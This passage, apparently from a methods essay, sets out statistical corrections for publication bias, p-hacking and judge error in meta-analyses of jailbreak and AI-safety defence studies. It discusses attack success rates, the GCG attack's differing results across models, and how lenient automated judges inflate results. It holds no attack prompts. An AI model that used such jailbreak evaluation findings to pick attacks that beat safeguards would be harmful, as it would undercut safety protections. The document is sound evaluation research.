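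P-hacking can also cause overcorrection. Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) ran simulations with the sample sizes that Carter and colleagues used, and found that p-hacking lowered the corrected estimates by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations with every correction tested. That is minor for a large effect, but it could reduce the estimate of a true effect of 0.2 to about zero.

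Corrections that agree in simulations can disagree badly on real data. Replication Index's *Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reran a simulation with a true effect of 0.2 and found that PET-PEESE, which estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study would find, gave 0.22 on average. The selection model did at least as well. But when Carter and colleagues applied both methods to research on ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it, the selection model gave an effect of 0.33 and PET-PEESE gave −0.27. The estimates have opposite signs, and the simulation gives no reason to prefer either one.

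McShane and colleagues conclude that reviewers should use selection models mainly to see how much the estimated effect depends on the assumed filter. If the estimate barely changes under different filters, selective reporting probably isn't responsible for the effect. They acknowledge the opposing view that an imperfect correction is better than none, particularly with many studies, but think real reporting decisions are too complicated for the corrected estimate to be reliable. The opposing view is reasonable when the alternative is to quote the uncorrected average, because that average is itself a selection model with $q$ set to 1.

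## Where the assumptions of selection models fail for AI safety papers

Selection models usually assume that researchers filter results by statistical significance, that studies differ in precision, that nobody alters a result before submitting it, and that each study contributes one result. AI safety papers probably violate all four assumptions. With better data, a reviewer can correct for some of these violations but not all.

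### When the threshold is the previous best

A filter at p = 0.05 makes little sense for papers that don't calculate p-values, and in the count that Arawjo cites, most benchmark papers reported no statistics. Researchers with a new attack are more likely to ask whether it beats the best published success rate or gets close to 100%. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is in safety research, but Karl and colleagues describe the same habit in machine learning generally.

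Let $b_i$ be the best published success rate when team $i$ decides whether to write up its result, $y_i$. A selection function for this situation is

$$w(y_i, b_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & y_i > b_i \\ r & 0.95 \le y_i \le b_i \\ q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the relative chance of reporting a result that falls short, and $r$ allows for papers that miss the record but still come close to 100%. If the record is below 95%, the middle case never arises, and the average chance of reporting becomes

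$$A_i = q + (1-q)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_i-\theta}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s_i^2}}\right)\right]$$

Suppose the true success rates of new attacks average 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each team tests its attack on 100 prompts, which adds a standard error of 4 points. The record is 85%. If teams report every result above the record and a tenth of the others, the reported results average about 88%.

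A selection model with a step at p = 0.05 would miss this. Even an attack that succeeds on only 70% of 100 prompts is about eleven standard errors above a no-attack baseline of 10%. Nearly every result is therefore significant, reported or not, so the model detects no missing results and gives an estimate of 88%.

A reviewer can also use changes in the record to estimate $q$. Suppose some teams faced a record of 80% and others a record of 85%. For every 100 reported results above 85%, the first group has 74 between 80% and 85%, and the second has 7. If attacks in the two groups are equally strong on average and vary in the same way, only the filter can explain the tenfold difference, so $q$ is 0.1. This method works for any distribution of true success rates.

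Existing software can fit a version of this model that omits the middle case. The reviewer subtracts the record from each result, so a positive difference means a new record. The reviewer then puts the step at a one-tailed p-value of 0.5, where the difference changes sign, and includes the record as a covariate with a coefficient of −1 to convert the average difference back into an average success rate.

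Fitting the model requires more data than most papers provide. The reviewer has to know the record each team faced, measured with the same target model, prompts, judge and number of attempts, and roughly when the team made its decision. If the team ran the rival attack itself, it may have set its own threshold, as Huang and colleagues did when they gave the rival far fewer attempts. Attacks also tend to build on earlier ones, so attacks that faced a higher record may really be stronger. Estimating the covariate's coefficient instead of fixing it at −1 allows for this, but then the correction again depends on assuming a normal distribution.

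### When standard errors barely differ

Many corrections work by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. The simplest is the funnel plot, a scatterplot of each study's estimate against its standard error. Without selective reporting, precise studies cluster near the average and imprecise ones spread evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If researchers drop small studies with weak results, one side of the wide end is missing. Egger's test checks for this gap by testing whether estimates change with the standard error.

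PET-PEESE turns the same pattern into a correction by fitting one of two regressions:

$$\text{PET: } y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \text{error} \qquad \text{PEESE: } y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i^2 + \text{error}$$

In both regressions, $\beta_0$ is the predicted result of a study with a standard error of zero. PET is the better approximation when there is no effect, and PEESE is better when there is one. The usual rule is therefore to use PEESE if PET's $\beta_0$ differs significantly from zero at the 10% level, and PET otherwise.

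These methods need standard errors that vary between studies, and safety papers that share a few benchmarks provide little variation. A success rate of 90% has a standard error of 0.03 on 100 prompts and 0.013 on 520. If every study uses the same 100 prompts and finds similar rates, the standard errors are nearly equal, so the points on the funnel plot lie almost in a row and the regression can't separate $\beta_0$ from $\beta_1$.

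Suppose a reviewer has 20 studies with success rates around 90%, ten on a small benchmark and ten on a larger one, and the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A plain average has a margin of error (half the width of the 95% interval) of 4 to 5 points. PET's margin depends on how much the benchmarks differ in size.

| Prompts in the two benchmarks | PET's margin of error |
|---|---|
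| 100 and 10,000 | 7 points |
| 100 and 520 | 12 points |
| 100 and 200 | 27 points |
| 100 and 100 | No estimate |

With 100 and 520 prompts, the correction would be larger than its own uncertainty only if selective reporting inflated results by more than 12 points.

The remaining variation in standard errors can be misleading, because the standard error of a success rate depends on the rate itself. *Efficacy and safety of nab-paclitaxel*, a cancer meta-analysis, notes that variance shrinks as proportions approach 0 or 1, which can make a funnel plot lopsided without any selective reporting. For example, three studies of 100 prompts each, with success rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, have standard errors of 5.0, 4.6 and 3.0 percentage points. Even if no results were withheld, PET with equal weights would extrapolate to a success rate of 145%. On the log odds scale, the studies' standard errors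 increase with the success rate instead, and PET would extrapolate to about 6%.

False alarms also occur in ordinary data. *Using selection models to assess sensitivity to publication bias* (Maier, VanderWeele and Mathur, 2022) describes a check on 28 sets of registered replications. Journals accept these studies before seeing the results, so there should be little or no publication bias. Egger's test found signs of bias in nine of the sets, while selection models found it in none.

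Selection models need less variation in precision, but without any they depend on an assumed shape for the true effects. If all studies have the same standard error, there is one distribution of reported results, $f(y)$. For almost any filter $w(y)$, an unfiltered distribution proportional to $f(y)/w(y)$ would produce the same reports. The 88% average in the example could come from a normal distribution of attacks around 80% and a tenfold filter, or from a skewed distribution around 88% and no filter. A sharp jump in the reported results at the record would favour the first explanation. But if the record keeps moving, the jumps fall in different places, and they blur together for a reviewer who doesn't know which record each team faced.

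Assuming a normal distribution leads to the first explanation whether or not it is right. That assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks, because success rates can't exceed 100% and most of the 36 configurations discussed earlier either hardly ever worked or worked about half the time or more. *A Robust Bayesian Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias* (2020) allows distributions with heavier tails than the normal, which can accommodate a few extreme results but not two separate clusters. The Copas model also makes the chance of reporting depend on the standard error, so it too works less well when studies share benchmarks.

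### When researchers change results before submission

A selection model assumes that researchers either report a result or leave it out, but they may also rerun or adjust a study until it passes the threshold. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) show that this can make the average published result more or less accurate than selective publication alone would.

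Fast p-hacking changes the p-value a lot at each step, for example by discarding an experiment and running it again. Slow p-hacking changes it a little at a time, for example by redefining which data points count as outliers. In safety research, retraining with a new seed is closer to fast p-hacking, while adjusting the judge's rubric or dropping a few awkward prompts is closer to slow p-hacking.

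In their model, researchers know that significant results are more likely to be published, and they weigh the gain from publication against the downsides of p-hacking. Slow p-hacking has two opposing effects. It raises the average published result by turning non-significant results into significant ones, which are published more often. But it also lowers that average, because the altered results land just past the significance threshold and so are smaller than most other significant results.

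The earlier hypothetical jailbreak, with a true log odds ratio of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.15, shows both effects. The threshold for significance is 0.294. Suppose researchers raise every result between 0.20 and 0.294 to exactly 0.294.

| Relative chance of reporting a non-significant result | Average reported effect, no p-hacking | Average reported effect, slow p-hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
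| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Slow p-hacking increases the bias when selection is weak and reduces it when selection is strong, as Cai and colleagues prove more generally. Fast p-hacking never reduces the bias. If researchers instead rerun each non-significant study once, the average rises from 0.33 to 0.36 in the middle row but stays at 0.39 in the bottom row, because non-significant results there are never published.

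Cai and colleagues then fitted the model to two real collections of studies. For nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented, the published effects averaged 0.53 standard deviations, while the estimated true average was 0.17. Selective publication without p-hacking would have produced an estimated published average of 0.96, so p-hacking may have removed 54% of the bias. In research on whether development aid increases economic growth, p-hacking increased the bias by an estimated 27%.

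These estimates are only suggestive. They assume normally distributed true effects, and they rely on results so far past the threshold that slow p-hacking couldn't have produced them. If the threshold for a jailbreak paper is a previous best of 95%, a new result can exceed it by at most five points, which leaves hardly any room for such results. Slow p-hacking may also do more harm in safety research. Cai and colleagues assume that researchers gain nothing from more p-hacking once a result is significant, but a team competing for the highest success rate benefits from every extra point.

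### When one paper contains many results

A jailbreak paper may test five attacks on six models and report 30 success rates. Treating them as 30 separate studies makes the pooled estimate look too precise. It also misrepresents how results are selected for publication, because a team may decide whether to publish based on its best result and then include the rest.

Suppose each paper contains six results like those in the hypothetical jailbreak, and appears only if at least one is significant. If the results are independent, 84% of the papers appear, and their results average 0.21, close to the true 0.20. If the six results are perfectly correlated, the average is 0.39, the same as if each paper had only one result. Real papers fall in between because their results share prompts and models. Reporting every result can therefore remove much of the bias, but a reviewer can't tell how much without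 knowing how strongly the results are correlated.

### Averaging over several corrections

A reviewer who doesn't know which correction to trust can use robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which applies several at once. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that combines 36 models. Each model assumes either an effect or none, either heterogeneity or none, and one of nine possibilities for bias: no bias, one of six step-function filters on p-values, PET, or PEESE. Models without bias get half of the initial weight, models with filters get a quarter, and models with PET or PEESE share the remaining quarter.

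The data then change the weights. If model $m$ starts with weight $\pi_m$ and assigns probability $p(\text{data} \mid m)$ to the observed results, its final weight is

$$\frac{\pi_m\, p(\text{data} \mid m)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(\text{data} \mid j)}$$

and the overall estimate is the weighted average of the 36 estimates.

Bartoš and colleagues applied this to nine notorious psychology experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Models that assume no bias fell from 50% of the weight to about 6%, while PET and PEESE rose from 25% to 68%. They also tried smaller sets of bias models. The Bayes factor in the table is how many times better the data were predicted by models that assume an effect than by models that assume none.

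| Bias models included | Average effect | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two filters that ignore the direction of the effect | 0.149 | 98 |
| All six filters | 0.097 | 1.9 |
| PET and PEESE | 0.013 | 0.23 |
| All six filters, PET and PEESE | 0.038 | 0.48 |

The first row shows strong support for precognition. That support disappears when the set includes filters that favour positive results, and selection here presumably did favour them.

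Averaging helps a reviewer who has included a good model but doesn't know which one it is. It can't help if every model is wrong, because the weights show only how well the models did relative to each other. In the example with a record of 85%, all six filters depend on p-values, so they would treat the reported and unreported results alike. PET and PEESE would have almost no variation in precision to work with, so their estimates would depend mostly on their prior distributions. Averaging these estimates would not correct for the actual filter.

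JASP, a free statistics program, lets users choose their own bias models. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2025) lists the available forms as PET, PEESE and step functions with custom p-value cutpoints. A reviewer could therefore add a step at the previous best result, but only after recoding the results as differences from it.

*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post by Replication Index, argues that RoBMA can pull an estimate towards zero both through the prior for the size of the effect and through the weight on models that assume no effect. Bartoš and Wagenmakers also warn that a very wide prior can shrink the averaged estimate heavily towards zero. Including models that assume no effect is reasonable for a defence that may do nothing, but a reviewer could leave them out for a well-known jailbreak, where usually only the size of the effect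 is in doubt.

In 15 comparisons with registered replications, ordinary random-effects estimates were on average 2.6 times as large as the replication results, while RoBMA's were 1.16 times as large. However, the evidence was inconclusive under RoBMA in 12 of the 15 cases, and RoBMA overcorrected in simulations with strong p-hacking.

Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis*, extend the method to papers with several results. Result $j$ in paper $i$ gets a component shared by the whole paper and another of its own:

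$$y_{ij} = \theta + \gamma_i + u_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how far the paper's average true effect is from the overall average, and $u_{ij}$ is the further variation within the paper. In a reanalysis of 412 results from 128 studies of family therapy, the version that ignored the grouping of results within studies would have given strong evidence of no effect, while the multilevel version gave only weak evidence.

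The multilevel version still applies the filter to each result separately, so it doesn't describe a team that publishes a whole paper because of one good result. It also doesn't handle several outcomes from one sample or a shared control group, both common in jailbreak papers. If five attacks share one no-attack baseline and that baseline is low by chance, all five will look too strong. Bartoš and colleagues suggest combining such results within each paper first, but acknowledge that this isn't ideal. In their simulations, the multilevel version usually beat its competitors, but they point out that the simulated filters resembled those in their own model.

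### How strong would selection have to be?

When a reviewer can't estimate the filter, they can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Mathur and VanderWeele developed this kind of sensitivity analysis, and Maier and colleagues recommend it when there are few studies or the usual assumptions are implausible. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* applies the method and reports that it assumes no particular distribution of effects and allows for related results within a paper.

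The reviewer divides the reported results into those that researchers would favour and those they wouldn't. If favoured results are $\eta$ times as likely to be reported, each reported unfavoured result stands for $\eta$ times as many studies as a favoured one, so it gets $\eta$ times the weight. With $n_F$ favoured results averaging $\bar y_F$ and $n_U$ unfavoured results averaging $\bar y_U$, all equally precise, the corrected average is

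$$\frac{n_F\,\bar y_F + \eta\, n_U\,\bar y_U}{n_F + \eta\, n_U}$$

Suppose a reviewer finds 12 studies of a defence. Nine are favoured, with an average log odds ratio of −1.4. The table shows what happens if the other three average −0.2 or +0.2.

| Favoured results are this many times as likely to be reported | Unfavoured average −0.2 | Unfavoured average +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | −1.10 | −1.00 |
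| 5 | −0.65 | −0.40 |
| 10 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| 21 | −0.35 | 0 |
| No limit | −0.20 | +0.20 |

In the first case, no amount of this kind of selection can erase the average effect, although the effect would shrink to −0.5 if significant results were nine times as likely to be reported as others. In the second, the effect would disappear if they were 21 times as likely. Selection that severe is possible, since Andrews and Kasy's estimates for economics experiments imply a ratio of about 26 to 34, although Cai and colleagues' estimate for nudges implies about 12. A full analysis would also calculate confidence intervals, which would probably include zero at a lower level of selection.

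The method works with shared benchmarks because it doesn't use differences in precision. A reviewer could also define a favoured result as one that beat the previous best, instead of one that was statistically significant. But the method assumes that the published unfavoured results resemble the ones that researchers left out, and here there are only three published studies to represent them. If every paper in the pool reports a success, there are no unfavoured results to reweight. The reviewer could look for some among the baselines in rival papers, but the researchers who ran those baselines had a reason to make them look weak.

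## Bias models: adjusting each study for its own errors

A bias model gives each study a probability distribution for its systematic error, then uses that distribution to shift the study's result and reduce its weight in the pooled estimate. Selection models treat chance as the only source of error in a reported number. If a lenient judge doubles a paper's attack success rate, a selection model will use the doubled rate.

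The method in this section comes from *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009), which developed it for medical reviews where studies vary in quality and few address the policymaker's exact question. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, call it influential and cite similar adjustments in research on hip replacement, diet and physical activity. The method doesn't correct for missing results, which need a selection model as well.

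### From a target question to an adjusted estimate

The reviewer first writes down the target question, specifying the population, technique, comparison and outcome. They then write a short protocol for an idealized version of each study, with the same aims as the original but no mistakes in carrying them out. The idealized study doesn't have to be practical.

The reader can find internal bias, the error in a study's estimate of its own estimand, by comparing the actual study with its idealized version. Comparing the idealized version with the target question then shows external bias, the difference between the study's estimand and the one the reader wants. Suppose a team tests a new attack on one list of requests and an old attack on another, and the reader cares about neither list. Without the idealized study, it would be hard to divide the resulting error into internal and external bias.

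Assessors then estimate the size of each bias. For an internal bias, they consider what effect the study would show, apart from chance, if the technique did nothing. They give a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this 67% range because people are better at judging moderately likely ranges than nearly certain ones. On the log scale, the middle of the range is the mean of the bias, and half the width is its standard deviation. For example, a range of odds ratios from 0.61 to 1.11 gives a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The means of separate biases add up, and so do their variances if the biases are independent.

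For study $i$, let the internal bias have mean $\mu_i^I$ and variance $v_i^I$, and the external bias mean $\mu_i^E$ and variance $v_i^E$. The reviewer subtracts both means from the estimate $y_i$ and adds both variances to the usual ones before weighting:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\mu_i^I-\mu_i^E)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2+v_i^I+\tau^2+v_i^E}$$

The standard error of the pooled estimate is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}$. As before, $s_i$ is the study's own standard error and $\tau^2$ is the heterogeneity, which now covers only the variation that the biases don't explain.

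Two ratios describe how much a study loses from each kind of bias:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+v_i^I}, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_i^E}$$

The weight for rigor, $\alpha_i$, is 1 for a study with no uncertainty about internal bias and falls towards 0 as that uncertainty grows. The weight for relevance, $\gamma_i$, does the same for external bias, as long as $\tau^2$ isn't zero. The study's weight in the pooled estimate is $1/(s_i^2/\alpha_i+\tau^2/\gamma_i)$.

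Some earlier methods gave each study a quality weight based on its design. Villner and Bottai describe one that gave randomized trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. Weighting alone can't correct for the direction of an error, so if every study exaggerates the effect, the weighted average will too.

### The three invented studies again

Suppose that in studies A and B, the people judging the responses knew which model had produced them. The assessors estimate that this bias has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Study A also compared its safety training with no safety training, but the reader wants to know what the method adds to ordinary safety training. The assessors estimate that this external bias has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. They find nothing wrong with study C.

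| Study | Reported log odds ratio | Total mean bias | Adjusted log odds ratio | Variance before | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| B | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| C | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The pooled estimate moves from −1.24 to −0.85. Study A had the largest weight before the adjustment and now has the smallest, at 25%.

The standard error falls from 0.42 to 0.30, even though the adjustments added a lot of uncertainty, because the estimate of $\tau^2$ drops from 0.364 to zero. The adjusted studies disagree less, and with their larger variances, chance can more easily explain the disagreement that remains. $Q$ is now 1.78, below the average of 2 expected from chance alone, which is why the estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero. If the reviewer had kept the old $\tau^2$, the standard error would have risen to 0.46.

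Assessors who know the results could make the pooled estimate look more precise by choosing bias adjustments that bring the studies' results closer together. Turner and colleagues recommend judging external bias from the idealized protocols, without seeing any results. They would like assessors to judge internal bias blind as well, but concede that experts may already know the results. Blinding would be difficult for well-known jailbreak papers, many of which give their success rates in the abstract.

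### The antenatal-care case

Turner and colleagues tested the method on studies of anti-D, an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. They had eight usable comparative studies, only one of which was a randomized trial. Many compared treated women with women from earlier years, and the doses, populations and outcomes often differed from those relevant to the UK health service. The official UK guidance had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies.

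Four assessors, the paper's own authors, judged the biases in all eight.

| Adjustment | Odds ratio for producing antibodies | 95% interval | Heterogeneity ($\tau^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.17–0.46 | 0.05 |
| Additive biases only | 0.29 | 0.14–0.57 | 0 |
| All biases | 0.25 | 0.11–0.56 | 0 |

Full adjustment moved the estimate about 10% further from no effect and nearly tripled its variance. Adjusting for additive biases, which don't depend on how well the treatment works, moved most of the individual estimates towards no effect. But the pooled estimate hardly changed, probably because the largest study, which found one of the weaker effects, lost much of its weight.

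The adjusted results still supported the conclusion that the injections work. The assessors' separate analyses gave odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31. *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* (2012), a later analysis of ten studies, found a bias-adjusted odds ratio of 0.31 (interval 0.17 to 0.56). These results are reassuring about the treatment, but they don't test the method, because nobody knows the true odds ratio.

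### The same errors in safety studies

The medical categories apply fairly well to AI safety studies. Turner and colleagues use "detection bias" for errors in measuring the outcome, such as those made by a lenient judge. They divide external bias into differences in population, intervention, control and outcome. In a jailbreak study, the population consists of the models and requests.

| Problem | Usual kind of bias | Likely direction |
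|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | Internal: detection | Raises attack success rates |
| Weak baseline | Internal if the researchers meant to make a fair comparison, otherwise external: control | Favours the new method |
| Weak attack on a defence | External: outcome | Favours the defence |
| Outdated model | External: population | Usually favours the attack |
| Unrealistic requests | External: population | Either |

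*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found several of these errors. Two versions of the attack GCG worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Common lists of test requests included some that models answer without a jailbreak, which raises success rates. They also included some that nobody could answer because they left out necessary information, which lowers success rates.

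Assessors would have to rely on judgment for most of these problems. Lenient judging is an exception because researchers can have people label the same responses and measure the difference.

Souly and colleagues did this with 1,361 responses from four models. Five paid labellers rated how useful each response would be to someone with a harmful goal, and the researchers converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared these scores with those of nine automated judges, including two of their own.

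| Judge | Average score minus human score |
|---|---|
| String matching (looks for refusal phrases) | +0.484 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.208 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.152 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | +0.012 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 |

String matching does so badly because it gives full marks to any response that doesn't refuse, however useless. Useless responses are common because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. When Souly and colleagues sent jailbreak prompts to a model with no safety training to make it refuse, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to get worse answers. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

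### Correcting a reported success rate of 0.80

Suppose a paper used string matching and reported an attack success rate of 0.80 on 100 prompts, with a standard error of 0.04. The measured bias of 0.484 can serve as the mean. The reviewer also needs to know how much the bias varies from study to study, which Souly and colleagues don't report, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.15. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.484 ≈ 0.32, and its standard error is

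$$\sqrt{0.04^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.155$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.62. The weight for rigor is 0.0016/0.0241, or about 0.07, so nearly all the uncertainty now comes from the judge, and testing more prompts would barely reduce it.

If the paper had used HarmBench's classifier instead, with a mean bias of 0.013 and an assumed spread of 0.05, the corrected estimate would be 0.79 with a standard error of 0.064. With no heterogeneity between studies, this paper would get about six times the weight of the one that used string matching.

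The assumed spread matters a lot, and it is easy to use the wrong number for it. Souly and colleagues report the string-matching bias as 0.484 ± 0.03, where 0.03 is half the width of a 95% interval, so the standard error is about 0.015. This standard error measures how precisely they estimated the *average* bias in their data. Labelling more responses would shrink it towards zero, but another paper's bias would still differ from the average because it would involve other attacks and models. A reviewer who used 0.015 as the spread would get a standard error of 0.043 and an interval from 0.23 to 0.40, which is much too narrow.

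The corrected 0.32 has other weaknesses. It estimates the average score human labellers would give, including partial credit, which isn't quite the share of successful attempts. The bias also depends on the mix of responses, and Souly and colleagues included a model without safety training to get enough harmful answers in their data. If the paper had reported a success rate of 0.30, subtracting 0.484 would have given an impossible rate of −0.18.

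### When the bias depends on the true rate

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. It counts some failures as successes, at a false positive rate $f$, and it recognizes only a share $t$ of the real successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the reported rate is

$$r = f(1-p)+tp$$

and the bias, $r-p$, equals $f(1-p)-(1-t)p$. When few attempts succeed, there are many failures to miscount, so the judge tends to overstate the rate. When most attempts succeed, it tends to understate it.

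Recent measurements show both cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. The five judges that need a language model all used the same one. JADES, which breaks each request into parts and scores the response on each, was the most accurate, agreeing with the human labels on 92.3% of the responses in the first set and 95.2% in the second. JADES and the first set come from the same team, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second set, which other researchers built.

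Mu's percentages are enough to estimate the number of each kind of mistake. In the set where people found a success rate of 22%, JADES counted four too many successes out of 330 responses, overstating the rate by 1.2 percentage points. In the set where people found about 53%, it counted nine too few out of 400, understating the rate by about 2 points.

These errors are far smaller than those of string matching, but some current judges are less accurate. On the 330 responses, the judge from JailbreakBench, another widely used benchmark, counted 55 of the 73 real successes and 30 of the 257 failures as successes. It overstated the success rate by only 3.6 points, because the 18 successes it missed offset most of the failures it wrongly counted.

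With both error rates, a reviewer can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{t-f}$$

This correction is better than subtracting an average bias if the error rates also hold for the new study. They may not, because Mu's second set contains no refusals, which are usually easy to judge.

Judge errors can also hide part of an effect. Suppose safety training cuts harmful responses from 60% to 20%, a log odds ratio of −1.79. With the JailbreakBench judge's error rates ($t$ = 0.75 and $f$ = 0.12), the reported rates would be about 50% and 24%, and the log odds ratio would be about −1.13, understating the training's effect by more than a third.

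Turner and colleagues call a bias like this proportional, because it multiplies the effect instead of adding to it. A proportional bias would disappear if the technique did nothing. If safety training had no effect, for example, the same inaccurate judge would report equal rates before and after it. Testing a defence only against weak attacks also creates a proportional bias, since a useless defence would look useless against those too. But giving a new attack more attempts than an old one would make it look better even if the two attacks were identical, so that bias is additive.

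In the antenatal studies, a dose higher than the UK one exaggerated the effect in proportion to how well the treatment worked. With one proportional bias $\beta$ and one additive bias $\delta$, the model is $y = \beta\theta+\delta+e$, which gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{y-\mu_\delta}{\mu_\beta}, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{s^2+v_\delta+\hat\theta^2 v_\beta}}{\mu_\beta}$$

Correcting for an error that hides part of an effect makes the estimate larger but less certain. In the safety-training example, $\mu_\beta$ is about 0.63, and dividing −1.13 by it recovers −1.79. With 100 prompts before and after training, the reported effect has a standard error of 0.31. If $\beta$ is uncertain by 0.1, the corrected effect has a standard error of 0.57.

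Some biases have both an additive and a proportional part. String matching, for example, recognizes plain refusals fairly well but counts as successes some of the useless answers that jailbreaks produce, so it makes more mistakes with a jailbreak than without one. A useless jailbreak could then seem to work, which is the additive part of the bias.

### Taking the biases from earlier studies

Assessors can use evidence from earlier studies instead of guessing how much bias a flaw causes, if someone has measured it in many of them. Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, divide trials into those at low and high risk of bias from a particular flaw. They estimate the bias in the high-risk trials from past meta-analyses and use that estimate as a prior in new meta-analyses.

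Their model separates three kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. The bias varies between studies within one meta-analysis, with variance $\kappa^2$. The average bias varies from one meta-analysis to another, with variance $\varphi^2$. And the overall mean bias is itself only an estimate, with variance $\sigma_0^2$. However large the studies are, a pool of $n$ high-risk studies can't have a variance below

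$$\frac{\kappa^2}{n}+\varphi^2+\sigma_0^2$$

Sterne's *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses* uses 250 medical trials in 33 meta-analyses to estimate the bias in trials where the staff enrolling patients might have been able to predict which treatment the next patient would get. On average, this flaw multiplied the odds ratio by 0.63, making treatments look better than they were. The variance of the bias was 0.25 between studies and 0.06 between meta-analyses, and the variance of its overall mean was 0.009.

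With these values, even an infinitely large flawed trial would have a standard error of 0.56, making it less informative than study B, whose standard error is 0.45. Pooling an unlimited number of flawed trials would still give a standard error of 0.26. In Sterne's example of a schizophrenia drug, adjustment reduced the flawed trials' share of the total weight from 81% to 37%.

The same limit would apply to jailbreak studies that share a judge. If ten papers all used string matching and each had a corrected standard error of 0.155, simple pooling would give a standard error of 0.05. But if the average bias also varies between groups of papers with a standard deviation of 0.10 (another assumed figure), the pooled standard error would be 0.11, and even a thousand papers couldn't bring it below 0.10. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such shared errors, so it probably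 makes pooled results look too precise.

Data-based priors assume that the new studies' biases resemble the old ones, which may not be true even for a single flaw. Sterne reports that inadequate blinding multiplied the odds ratio by 0.75 when outcomes were subjective but made almost no difference on average when they were objective. Nobody seems to have assembled a comparable collection for safety research, with human labels for the responses behind many separate papers. A University of Porto project description says the Cochrane handbook lists the medical version of this approach as a possible strategy, but that Cochrane can't yet recommend it.

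*Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines data with opinion by weighting each by its precision. Suppose an assessor reads the paper with the 0.80 success rate, sees that many of its responses look useful, and estimates the string-matching bias at 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Combining this estimate with the measured bias of 0.484 and the assumed spread of 0.15 gives a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so the corrected success rate is 0.38 instead of 0.32. This counts the same evidence twice if the assessor's opinion was already based on Souly and colleagues' measurements.

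### The objection that the biases are only opinion

A fair criticism of bias models is that they let assessors' opinions change a result. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, reply that making no adjustment is also an opinion, and an extreme one, because it assumes that the bias is exactly zero. In the formulas, ordinary pooling sets every bias mean and variance to zero. Excluding a flawed study amounts to giving its bias an infinite variance, as if the study contained no information. Most reviewers would probably hesitate to defend either assumption if they had to state it.

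This is a good argument against leaving biases out, but it doesn't show that assessors can estimate them. The 2020 paper tested whether they can, using pairs of medical trials that a statistical model had rated as the most and least biased in their meta-analyses. Six experts read descriptions of the trials without the results. In 68% of their judgments, they considered the two trials equally biased. When they chose one, their choice matched the model's rating 79% of the time for blinding and for whether staff could predict treatment assignments, but only 56% of the time for missing outcome data. Guessing would have matched 50% of the time. The model's ratings were also uncertain, so some of the mismatches may have come from errors in those ratings.

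Assessors seem to recognize some flaws better than others, and there is little reason to expect safety researchers to do better. Safety researchers may also have a stake in the answer, for example if they work for a company whose defence is in the pooled evidence. Turner and colleagues suggest that when a decision is politically sensitive, the interested parties should approve the assessors in advance, and the completed checklists and bias estimates should be public. Critics could then replace any estimate they dispute and recalculate the result.

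The work is also slow. In the antenatal case, one person spent at least three hours per study completing the checklist, and each assessor spent at least two hours per study. At that rate, a review of 50 jailbreak papers with four assessors would take at least 550 hours of work.

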